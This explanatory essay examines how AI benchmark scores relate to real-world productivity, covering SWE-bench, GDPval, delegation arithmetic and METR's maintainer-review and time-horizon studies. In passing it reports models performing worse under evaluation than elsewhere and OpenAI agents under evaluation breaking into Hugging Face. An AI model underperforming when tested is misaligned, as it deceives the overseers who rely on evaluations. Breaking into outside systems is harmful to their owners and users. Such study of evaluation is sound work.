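# From AI benchmark scores to real-world effect: which processes a model speeds up, and how evaluators can tell

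## What does a benchmark score measure, and what does it leave out?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. The tasks may be exam questions, programming problems or puzzles. A program, a person or another model grades each answer, and the score is usually the percentage of right answers. Companies publish these scores when they release a model. Readers often take them as a sign of how the model will affect the work of programmers, security teams or scientists, but a benchmark alone can't support so broad a conclusion.

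*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon that its makers want to know about, a task that stands in for it, and a metric that turns the answers into a number. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences with a team of 29 experts. About 53% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

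### How a score is made

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a coding benchmark built from past changes to open-source software. On GitHub, a website that hosts much of this software, users file an "issue" to report a bug or request a feature, and a programmer responds with a "pull request", a proposed change to the code. The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

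SWE-bench Verified is a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that human annotators checked for clear descriptions and fair tests. One task began as a bug report about SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and a programmer fixed the bug by changing five lines. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, use it to show how simple many of the tasks are. The annotators thought an experienced engineer would need under 15 minutes, and the bug report included a possible fix.

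The model gets the report and a copy of the code as it stood before the repair. It never sees the human fix or the tests that came with it. *SWE-bench Verified*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes how Epoch runs such tasks today. The model works in a sealed environment without network access, where it can run commands and edit files. Epoch deletes the project's later history so that the model cannot look up the answer. When the model stops, a program runs two groups of tests on the changed code, and nobody reads the code itself. The tests that failed because of the bug must now pass, and the tests that passed before must still pass. If any test in either group fails, the task scores zero.

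Security puzzles have a simpler grader. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 puzzles from "capture the flag" contests, where teams exploit deliberate weaknesses to recover a secret string, the flag. In one puzzle, the flag is on a small web server behind a login that requires several one-time passwords. The model gets a one-line goal, the server's address and a copy of the server's files with a dummy flag. It types commands, reads the output and tries again until it submits an answer or runs out of turns. The model scores 1 if it submits the right string and 0 otherwise. *Cybench* rates each puzzle's difficulty by the fastest human team's time in the contest, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours.

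GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to look up. One question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and four possible differences in energy between them, and the solver must pick a difference large enough to tell the states apart. A short-lived state has an uncertain energy, so the solver must first work out the size of that uncertainty. In Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a public version of the test, the model replies with a letter and a program checks it against the answer key, so good reasoning that ends in the wrong letter earns no credit. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts in the relevant field scored 65%, while skilled non-experts who spent over half an hour per question with full web access scored 34%. Guessing yields 25%. Most testers now use GPQA Diamond, a subset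 of 198 questions that two experts got right and most non-experts got wrong.

Models now score near the maximum on all three tests. The best model in the original SWE-bench experiments solved 1.96% of the tasks. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% on the Verified subset. Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 Cybench puzzles on its Claude Mythos Preview, which solved them all, according to *Section 3*, a set of unofficial notes on the model's safety documentation. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on GPQA Diamond.

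These numbers mostly leave out work that somebody did before the test began or would have to do after it. A user had already noticed the SymPy bug and described it well, and the maintainers had agreed that it deserved a fix. The contest organisers guarantee that their server has a vulnerability, a guarantee that a security team at work does not have. Researchers are seldom given four options that include the right answer. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual reasoning test as text-only, easy to grade, and short enough for a human expert to finish in several hours. This format makes testing cheap and repeatable, but it also excludes most of what surrounds a task at work.

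### The loops that a model might speed up

Much of that surrounding work runs in loops, which are repeating processes where the result of one round feeds the next. For example, a baker developing a new loaf kneads the dough for ten minutes, lets it rise for three hours, bakes it for forty minutes, and spends another ten tasting the bread and adjusting the recipe. The cycle time, which is the length of one round including the waiting, is four hours. The bottleneck is the step that limits how fast the whole loop can run, in this case the rise. A machine that kneads in one minute saves the baker nine minutes per round, while a warm cabinet that halves the rise saves an hour and a half.

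The operational effect of either purchase is the change it causes in the loop's speed, cost, volume or success rate, such as more trial loaves in a week or fewer thrown away. Nobody could work out this effect from the kneading speed alone.

The same terms apply to the kinds of work the three test items come from. In the security loop, "triage" means deciding which reported flaws are real and which are urgent.

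| Loop | One round | What feeds the next round | Where the test item fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | specify → write → review → release | users' bug reports and requests | writing, for a small bug with a clear report |
| Security | find → triage → fix → install | new flaws, including any that the fix introduced | finding, on a system with a deliberate weakness |
| Science | hypothesise → experiment → interpret | a result that changes the hypothesis | background knowledge for hypothesising and interpreting |

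### From a score to an effect

A high benchmark score leads to an operational effect only if several conditions hold. The test task has to resemble the real task, the output has to be usable, and somebody has to adopt the model. The step that the model speeds up has to matter to the whole process, and the output of that process has to matter to the world. Any of these factors can make the effect smaller or larger than the score suggests.

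SWE-bench Verified resembles real work more than most tests do, because its tasks come from issue reports that real maintainers received and programmers resolved, but its range is narrow. Brand and Denain point out that the selection favours clear reports with one well-defined solution, that around 90% of the fixes would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and that nearly half come from Django, a web framework. A model with a high score can repair small, well-described faults in familiar Python code.

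Test conditions can also make a model perform worse than it would in use. Epoch cuts off the network for good reason, but a model inside a company may be able to search the documentation or ask a colleague what the report meant. Results also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts. Claude 3.7, a 2025 model, scored 62.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 70.2% with a custom scaffold, so a user with better tools than the tester's may get more out of the same model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that in some experiments models have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere.

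Correct code is not always usable. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which an AI agent wrote working code that still needed a good deal of human effort before a real project could use it. All-or-nothing grading can also undervalue a model's work. Epoch instructs models not to change the tests, because otherwise a model might make a sound repair but score zero for renaming a function, a mistake a human colleague could fix in a minute.

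Adoption varies so much between sectors that the same level of ability can have different effects. Bengio and colleagues report that coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release, whereas medical systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) cites the organisation's own polling, which found that even people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task. But a modest saving adds up quickly when millions of people make it every day.

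A benchmark score also leaves out the other steps in the process that the tested task belongs to. Epoch AI suggests that physical testing could slow innovation even if models produced many more good ideas. Bengio and colleagues note that in AI research it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model. Writing the change faster doesn't shorten that wait. A model that did shorten it could have a large effect even with an unremarkable score.

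The last link is easy to forget because it doesn't depend on what the model or its users do. A company can release twice as many features and have its customers ignore them. A single repair to a component that millions of machines share may be worth more than all of those features.

### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are best at comparing models. Every model faces the same tasks under the same scoring rule, and if the testers also hold the scaffold constant, a gap between two models' scores is hard to attribute to anything but the models. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* uses one setup for all models. Outsiders can also repeat a fixed test. Epoch AI, for example, runs GPQA Diamond itself and compares the results with the scores that developers report. Microsoft (2026) recommends that buyers use scores as a filter when choosing a model. A model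 at 30% on SWE-bench is probably not ready for production use, and one at 90% probably has the raw ability for complex work, but buyers still have to try it on their own tasks.

Benchmarks also show trends, at least until models reach the ceiling. Claude Fable 5 led the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 by 6.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified in R&D World's table, and by 10.8 points on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor with tasks in four programming languages. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists further successors, some with longer tasks or with images in the bug reports. Because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, Epoch AI can combine many of them into one index and watch for changes in the pace of progress. It is much less clear how much a point on such a scale is worth. The forum post *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues that most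 benchmark scores have no natural unit. They are percentages of a chosen set of puzzles rather than a real-world quantity such as hours of human working time.

A third use is early warning. According to Epoch AI, cybersecurity benchmarks were arguably cause for alarm even before July 2026, when OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A benchmark can reveal a dangerous ability before people start using a model, while a field study has to wait until they do. For this purpose, a benchmark may therefore be more useful even if it is less precise.

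Critics reply that a score guarantees almost nothing about how a system will behave in use. Koyejo argues in *Compass and certificate* that both sides are right, but want to use the same number for different purposes. A developer wants a compass to tell whether the latest version is better than the last, whereas a regulator or a hospital wants a certificate that the system is good enough, which requires the score's absolute level to be meaningful.

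Koyejo's best evidence comes from image recognition. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a fresh test set for ImageNet, a standard benchmark, and ran existing models on it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models ranked in almost the same order. So the old scores ranked the models well but were poor measures of their absolute accuracy. This is one case, and Koyejo cautions that the ranking can fail too if some developers train specifically for a test and others do not.

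Mistakes in reading a benchmark score affect different people depending on how the score is used. A team that misreads a score while developing a model wastes its own training cycle. When a score is used to approve systems and an unready one passes, the harm reaches people who had no part in the measurement. A company can run a pilot before it commits to a system, but a regulator has less room to experiment and faces developers who optimise for whatever threshold it writes into the rules.

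Estimating operational effect requires more information than either use does. A good certificate would cover how the model behaves where people actually use it, so it would largely settle whether the test resembles the work and whether the output is usable. But adoption, the position of the bottleneck and the value of what the loop produces are facts about the organisation and its surroundings, and an evaluator has to look for them there.

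## Why can a much faster step leave the whole process almost unchanged?

Suppose a software team needs ten working days to get a change from idea to users. The team spends one day specifying the change and three days writing it. The change then waits two days for a reviewer, spends one day in review and rework, and waits three more days for the next release. A model that lets the team write code five times as fast cuts the writing from 3 days to 0.6. The whole process then takes 7.6 days instead of 10, so it is only 1.32 times as fast.

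Amdahl's law gives the general rule. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about machines that speed up only one part of a program. If a step takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, then:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the example, p is 0.3 and s is 5, so the speedup is 1 / (0.7 + 0.06), or 1.32. The 0.7 is the share of the time that the model doesn't reduce, and it limits the speedup. Even if writing took no time, the cycle would last seven days and the speedup would be 1.43. Half of the ten days is waiting, so a team that halved both waits would save 2.5 days even if it wrote no faster.

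*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a motor factory where a robot took over soldering cables from an operator who also had two other jobs at that stage. The researchers calculated that the stage could then handle 81% to 99% more motors. But it had accounted for only about a tenth of the 3,197 seconds that each motor took, so they estimated that the whole process would gain about 5%.

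The share p must be a share of time, which can differ greatly from the share of cases. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating governance reviews, warns that a success rate on routine cases doesn't show whether the remaining cases take more work than average. If a help desk gets 80 routine requests that take ten minutes each and 20 awkward ones that take an hour each, a model that deals with every routine request handles 80% of the cases but removes only 40% of the working time.

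### A faster step can lengthen the next queue

Amdahl's law holds the other steps fixed. In practice, programmers who write faster may submit more changes, and each change needs a reviewer. If the reviewers can handle 10 changes a day, a simple queue model gives the average time that a change spends in review, waiting included:

days in review = 1 / (10 − arrivals per day)

At 6 arrivals a day, a change spends a quarter of a day in review. At 9 arrivals it spends a full day, and at 9.5, two days. At 10 or more, the delay keeps growing.

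The model assumes that changes arrive at random, at a constant average rate. It also assumes that review times vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones, and that the reviewers work through a single queue as if they were one person. Nobody in the model withdraws a change, and the rates stay constant long enough for the average queue length to become stable. Real reviewers may hurry when the queue is long, and changes that arrive more evenly cause less delay. Delays still rise steeply near full capacity in most such cases, because a team with little slack takes a long time to clear the backlog from a bad day.

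Suppose the tool that saved 2.4 days of writing also raised the number of changes arriving for review from 6 to just over 9.6 a day. The extra time in review would cancel the saving, so each change would reach users no sooner than before, but the team would ship 60% more changes. An evaluator who measured only cycle time would find no effect and miss the increase in output.

### When does handing over a task save time?

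Even the fivefold gain in writing is hard to get, because somebody has to instruct the model and check what it produces. Suppose a failure means that the person does the task from scratch. The expected time is then the prompting time, plus the checking time, plus the probability of failure multiplied by the time to do the task oneself. Handing over the task saves time only if

success probability > (prompting time + checking time) / time to do it oneself

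Suppose a report takes an hour to write. If the writer can prompt the model in 5 minutes and check the result in 10, the model has to succeed more than 25% of the time to save time on average. If checking takes 40 minutes, the threshold rises to 75%, so a model that succeeds half the time would waste time overall instead of saving it.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made the same correction for *GDPval*, a benchmark of computer-based tasks from 44 occupations. They collected the tasks from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Other experts then compared a model's finished work with a human's without knowing which was which. On a subset of 220 tasks, a human expert took 404 minutes on average. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, took about 4.5 minutes, 90 times faster, but grading a model's attempt took 109 minutes.

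But graders preferred GPT-5's work to the human's only 39% of the time. An expert who tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if it falls short would need 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 minutes, or about 360 minutes. This reduces the speedup from 90 times to 1.12 times. The last column below assumes the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough.

| Model | Preferred to the human's work | Speedup, model time only | With review, one attempt | With review, repeated attempts |
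|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o was the fastest of the four models but would have slowed the experts down. With these times, the threshold from the delegation formula is about 28%. GPT-4o is well below that, and o4-mini is just above it.

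The correction probably overstates how much work people would redo. When Patwardhan and colleagues had experts re-examine GPT-5's losing attempts, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and a person would rarely redo such work from scratch. But the calculation also leaves out the damage from disastrous mistakes and the time somebody at work would spend writing the full instructions that the benchmark supplies. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to less than half their length.

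*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) replaces the assumption about rework with a range. GPT-5's speedup with one attempt ranges from 1.12, if a failed attempt means redoing the whole task, to 3.56, if it requires no extra work. The upper figure doesn't depend on the model's quality. Much better models have appeared since, but even a flawless one that answered instantly could not exceed a speedup of 3.7 in this workflow as long as an expert spent 109 minutes reviewing each answer.

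A more accurate model should need less checking, but the time saved may not be proportional to the gain in score. Lijo models checking as a search in which the worker needs κ minutes on average to find an error that is there. A worker who correctly weighs checking time against the harm from missed errors then checks for about 2.3κ fewer minutes each time the error rate falls tenfold, as long as checking is still worthwhile. Suppose κ is five minutes and missed errors are so harmful that even a 0.1% error rate justifies checking. Going from 90% to 99% accuracy then saves about 11.5 minutes, and so does going from 99% to 99.9%, although the second gain is only 0.9 percentage points. When missed errors do less harm, checking stops being worthwhile at a higher error rate. In Lijo's example, where a missed error leads to ten hours of lost time later, this happens at an error rate of 0.85%, so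 going from 99% to 99.9% saves less than a minute. However, to be confident that a model's error rate is below 0.85%, someone would first have to check 352 of its drafts and find no errors.

### Chains and weak links

Many tasks consist of steps that each depend on the one before. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, failures are independent, and nobody repairs them, it completes a 20-step task only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is 82%. An evaluator who looks only at single steps can therefore overestimate how often the model will finish the whole job. They can also underestimate an improvement, since a gain of four percentage points per step more than doubles the number of finished jobs in this example.

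Economists call a similar structure O-ring production. Michael Kremer introduced this model in 1993 and named it after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. The qualities of the tasks multiply, so one bad task spoils good work on all the others. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a drummer who is only mostly on the beat.

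Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the related idea of weak links to the whole economy. Their model depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number that measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. They set it below 1, which means that every task is essential. If the elasticity is one half and all tasks have equal weight, total output Y follows from the output of each task like this:

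1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …

This is Amdahl's law in another form. Two tasks that produce 10 units each give a total of 5. If the first becomes infinitely productive, the total rises only to 10.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than its 1970s equivalent, but its user is not 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide things like which hypothesis to test. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes an illustrative calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, about half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%.

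Forecasts differ on how long weak links will limit growth. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues as in the past. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come much sooner and therefore predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The same uncertainty about substitution affects estimates of how much AI labour can speed up AI research when computing power is scarce.

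*O-Ring Automation*, by Gans and Goldfarb, shows how automating one task can improve the others by giving the worker more time for them. Suppose a worker splits eight hours evenly between two tasks, the quality of each equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the two, 4 × 4 = 16. If a machine takes over the first task at the same quality of 4, the worker can spend all eight hours on the second, and output doubles to 4 × 8 = 32, even though the machine does the first task no better than the worker did. The example overstates the usual gain, because doubling the time spent on a task seldom doubles its quality, but output still rises whenever extra time improves the second task. Testing the machine on the first task alone would miss this gain.

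Whether the worker benefits is less certain. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, notes that lawyers with 90% of their work automated might do the remaining 10% better and attract more clients, or there might be fewer lawyers. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare two occupations in which computers took over routine tasks. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%, whereas inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their employment rose by 175%. According to Gans, their explanation is that pay rises when the remaining tasks demand more expertise and falls when they demand less.

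### When the model speeds up the bottleneck

In the same equations, a small improvement at the right step can have a large effect. Suppose 9 changes arrive each day, and a model helps the reviewers handle 12 a day instead of 10. The reviewers are only 20% faster, but the average time in review falls from a day to a third of a day.

The ten-day cycle shrinks more if a model shortens the waits. Suppose it gives each change a dependable first review immediately, which removes the two-day wait, and automates enough of the release checks to cut that wait from three days to half a day. The cycle falls to 5.5 days even though the programmers write no faster. If the team then adds the fivefold gain in writing speed, the cycle falls to 3.1 days. That gain makes this process 1.77 times as fast, compared with 1.32 times for the original, because writing now takes up a much larger share of the cycle.

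An evaluator can't assign a fixed value to a faster step. A coding model that barely affects a company today may matter a good deal after the company fixes its release process, even if the model and its score stay the same.

### When a cheap step changes the process

Amdahl's law also applies only if people keep doing the same steps in the same order, and they may not once one step takes almost no time. Suppose half of the team's releases turn out not to be what users wanted, so getting a feature right takes two ten-day rounds on average. When code is quick to write, the team can spend its specification day showing users working prototypes. If this raises the success rate from 50% to 80%, a feature takes an average of 1.25 rounds of 7.6 days, or 9.5 days instead of 20. The process is then 2.1 times as fast, mostly because the team repeats fewer rounds.

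In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) work out when a company should hand several steps to an AI model together and check only the final result. In their formula, the expected human time is the time for one check divided by the probability that every step succeeds, because the worker tries again after each failure. In one example, three steps take a person 25, 6 and 8 minutes (reading the paper's time units as minutes), and the AI model succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time.

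If the company decides about each step separately, the person keeps the first two and delegates the third, and the process takes 35.4 minutes in total. If the model instead attempts all three, with a four-minute check at the end of each attempt, it succeeds only 26% of the time. It needs about four attempts on average, so the checks take 15.6 minutes in total. The best arrangement therefore gives the model a step that it usually fails, because keeping that step would force the person to intervene partway through. This result generously assumes that the final check always catches a failure and takes no longer for three steps than for one.

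The order of the steps matters too. In another of their examples, a process has two steps that suit the model and two that don't. Delegating both suitable steps is worthwhile if they are next to each other, but if the two kinds alternate, it is better not to use AI at all.

Progress in models can therefore have uneven effects. A better model may change little until a longer chain becomes the cheapest arrangement. Then the company reorganises and gets the gain all at once. *Workflows and Automation* gives another reason for this pattern. Doing one task often teaches workers how to do the next, so they may keep doing the first tasks that a machine could take over. The large gain comes when the machine can also do the rest of those linked tasks.

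*Mapping AI into Production* provides experimental evidence that redesigning work matters, from a trial with 515 fast-growing startups. According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, all the firms received access to leading models and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the others attended general workshops on entrepreneurship. The first group found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Because both groups had the same models, no benchmark could have predicted the difference.

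The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms. Startups have few established routines to replace, so redesign may be more expensive for older companies. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied American factories that adopted industrial AI and found that productivity fell at first and recovered later, and that young firms fared better than old ones. An evaluator who stopped measuring after the first year could mistake the early losses from reorganising for a lack of effect.

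### When the model does work that nobody did before

A speedup compares two ways of doing the same work, but people may use a faster tool to do more work. In a 1988 reply to Amdahl, the computer scientist John Gustafson argued that people given a more powerful computer tend to solve larger problems rather than finish the old ones sooner.

Suppose a small company has 200 old programs without tests. Writing tests would take a programmer a day per program, so nobody has ever done it. A model now writes them, and a programmer spends ten minutes checking each set. This adds about 33 hours of work and saves none, because the company was never going to spend 200 days writing the tests. The company gains the value of the tests, but if it was right that a set wasn't worth a day's work, each set is worth less than roughly a day.

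Amdahl's law doesn't cover this gain, because the work wasn't part of the old process. The delegation formula changes too. A shop owner who can't program would need effectively infinite time to do the task alone, so even a low success rate can meet the threshold. If the owner can recognise a failure, it wastes only the time spent prompting and checking. A model that an experienced programmer would find too unreliable may therefore still give the owner software they would otherwise go without. One startup in the trial built a system for classification, compliance checks and bid pricing without hiring any technical staff, and went from no revenue to $40,000 in ten weeks.

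The condition about recognising failure can be hard to meet. A shop owner can see whether a price list displays correctly but may not notice that the program exposes customers' addresses.

### When one good attempt is enough

Repeated attempts can make up for the low success rate of a long chain of steps. A model that completes 20 dependent steps only 36% of the time has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A model with a 10% success rate would need 44 attempts for the same chance. If a program can pick out the right answer, as a proof checker or a good set of tests can, the user needs only one success. A benchmark that counts only the first attempt would then badly understate what the model can do.

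Making more attempts helps only if checking them is quick. Reviewing ten attempts at a GDPval task, at 109 minutes each, would take an expert about 18 hours, while doing the task by hand takes less than seven. The attempts also have to differ, because more of them won't help if the model gets the task wrong in the same way every time.

The checker has to be accurate as well, especially when right answers are rare. Suppose 10% of attempts are right, and the checker accepts all of those and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts it accepts 100 right answers and 45 wrong ones, so nearly a third of what it accepts is wrong.

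Another model can sometimes do the checking. Lijo had an AI reviewer check short financial briefs, some of which contained a deliberate error. The reviewer caught every error when it looked up all nine relevant lines in the source documents. But its instructions penalized lookups, and how much it checked depended on the error rate it expected. In one test, 30% of the briefs contained an error. A reviewer given the correct rate let no errors through, while one that Lijo had told to expect 3% usually looked up nothing and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of the briefs.

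## How much of the work that passes a test is usable?

Coding benchmarks check work with automated tests. Open-source projects also have maintainers, who read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified.

### Changes that pass the tests but not the review

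METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects: scikit-learn (a machine learning library), Sphinx (a documentation generator) and pytest (a testing tool). The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes, which covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. Five models wrote the changes, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from autumn 2025. The automated tests had passed 265 of the changes. The other 31 had failed, and METR included them to see whether good work was failing the tests.

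The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They could not run the usual automatic checks on such old versions of the code, so METR told them that the changes had passed a test-based grader. It also asked them not to penalise a change for lacking new tests, since nobody had told the models to write any.

Reviewers differ, so a rejection does not prove that the code is bad. METR therefore mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model scores 50% if maintainers accept 34% of its changes. After this adjustment, maintainer acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was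 34.9 points.

The maintainers rejected changes mainly because they didn't fix the reported problem, broke other parts of the program, or worked but were badly written, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied between models, which the test scores didn't show. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on 60 of the 95 issues, up from 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its changes because most of the additional passing changes were badly written. Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed only three more than Claude 4 Opus, and its improvement was mostly in code quality. GPT-5 passed 61 but wrote much worse code than the Anthropic models.

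Most of the rejected changes do not seem to have been nearly finished. When METR loosened the standard to count any change the maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to acceptable, the models' scores were still only about half of their automated scores.

The evidence on the trend is much weaker. Maintainer acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that led the benchmark when they came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, maintainer acceptance rose faster than the automated score.

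METR also warns against treating the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas a human contributor usually gets to revise. The study therefore gives something closer to a range for the usable share, from the share maintainers accepted, if comments could save none of the rejected changes, to about the test score, if one round of comments could save them all. But each round takes up a reviewer's time. METR suggests that the gap makes its early-2025 finding, that AI slowed experienced developers down, slightly less surprising.

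Similar gaps exist outside programming. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases from fields such as education, healthcare and law. One is a widely used hospital model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model did well in its developer's validation, but in use it missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts on 18% of patients. A collection of known cases can show that such gaps can be large, but not how common they are.

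### Faults in the tests

METR's 31 failed changes gave little sign that the tests were too harsh. The changes covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid change on only one of those issues. OpenAI found many more faults in SWE-Bench Pro, the harder successor to SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, 286 of which an automated filter flagged as suspicious. In one review, AI agents that could run the code investigated each flagged task before a researcher made the final decision, and this review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation to use it.

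The table shows the four faults that OpenAI found, with invented examples. It also includes contamination, which means that a model's training data contains test answers.

| Fault | Example | Likely error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Over-strict tests | The tests require one exact wording of an error message | Too low |
| Missing requirements | The tests expect support for a file format that the instructions leave out | Too low |
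| Misleading instructions | The instructions ask for one behaviour and the tests require another | Too low |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check only half of the requested feature | Too high |
| Contamination | The model saw the human fix during training | Too high |

Many of these faults arise because benchmark makers reuse material that programmers wrote for another purpose. A programmer writes tests to confirm one particular fix, often after a long discussion with the maintainers. The model gets neither the discussion nor the fix, so it may write a good solution that those tests reject.

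Contamination also arises because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from public projects, so the human fixes were on the web for model developers to collect as training data. Epoch AI's sealed environment blocks access to those fixes during the test but can't remove them from what the model has already learned. OpenAI concluded in an earlier investigation that contamination and design faults kept SWE-bench Verified from meaningfully measuring coding ability. It now wants experienced software developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

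Broken tasks in a benchmark can inflate a model's score as well as hide its successes. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is now 587 of the 731 tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 75 broken ones. Some of these probably had tests that let an incomplete fix through. In others, the model may have guessed a missing requirement from the surrounding code, or remembered it. An evaluator would have to rescore the models on the sound tasks alone to learn the net effect of these errors.

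The 30% figure may be too low, because the reviewers examined only the tasks that the filter had flagged. The engineers named low test coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents named it in 4.1%, so an automated audit may be worse than engineers at catching the faults that inflate scores.

### How the time horizon works

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR proposed a measure of the size of the tasks a model can complete, which a pass rate doesn't show, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

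The researchers timed experts attempting tasks from two existing collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, and 66 shorter new ones, mostly in software and machine learning. A task's length is the average time of the people who succeeded at it, or an estimate if nobody did. Models then attempted the same tasks, usually several times each.

Next, the researchers fit a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the human time t:

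P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b × log₂ t))

Here a reflects how capable the model is, and b how quickly its success rate falls each time the tasks double in length. The model has a 50% chance of success when a = b × log₂ t, so its horizon is 2^(a/b). Suppose a is 3.6, b is 0.6 and t is in minutes. The horizon is then 2⁶, or 64 minutes. The model has a 77% chance of success on a 16-minute task and a 23% chance on a 256-minute task. Its chance is 80% on a task of about 13 minutes.

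The last step is to plot the horizons of leading models against their release dates. Every doubling has the same height on the vertical axis, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time.

Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, which means it had about an even chance of completing tasks like METR's that take a skilled person that long. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers, uses this figure to explain the measure. The figure doesn't mean that the model worked for almost five hours, or that it could do half of a programmer's daily work.

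In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) explains that the 80% horizon is calculated from the same two numbers, a and b, as the 50% horizon, so it is not a separate measurement. If a model gets better at very hard tasks, the fitted curve can flatten, which may lower the 80% horizon even though the model has not become worse at anything. METR adds that estimating a speedup from a horizon requires much richer data, such as editor logs or screen recordings of people working with a model.

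### The November 2026 update

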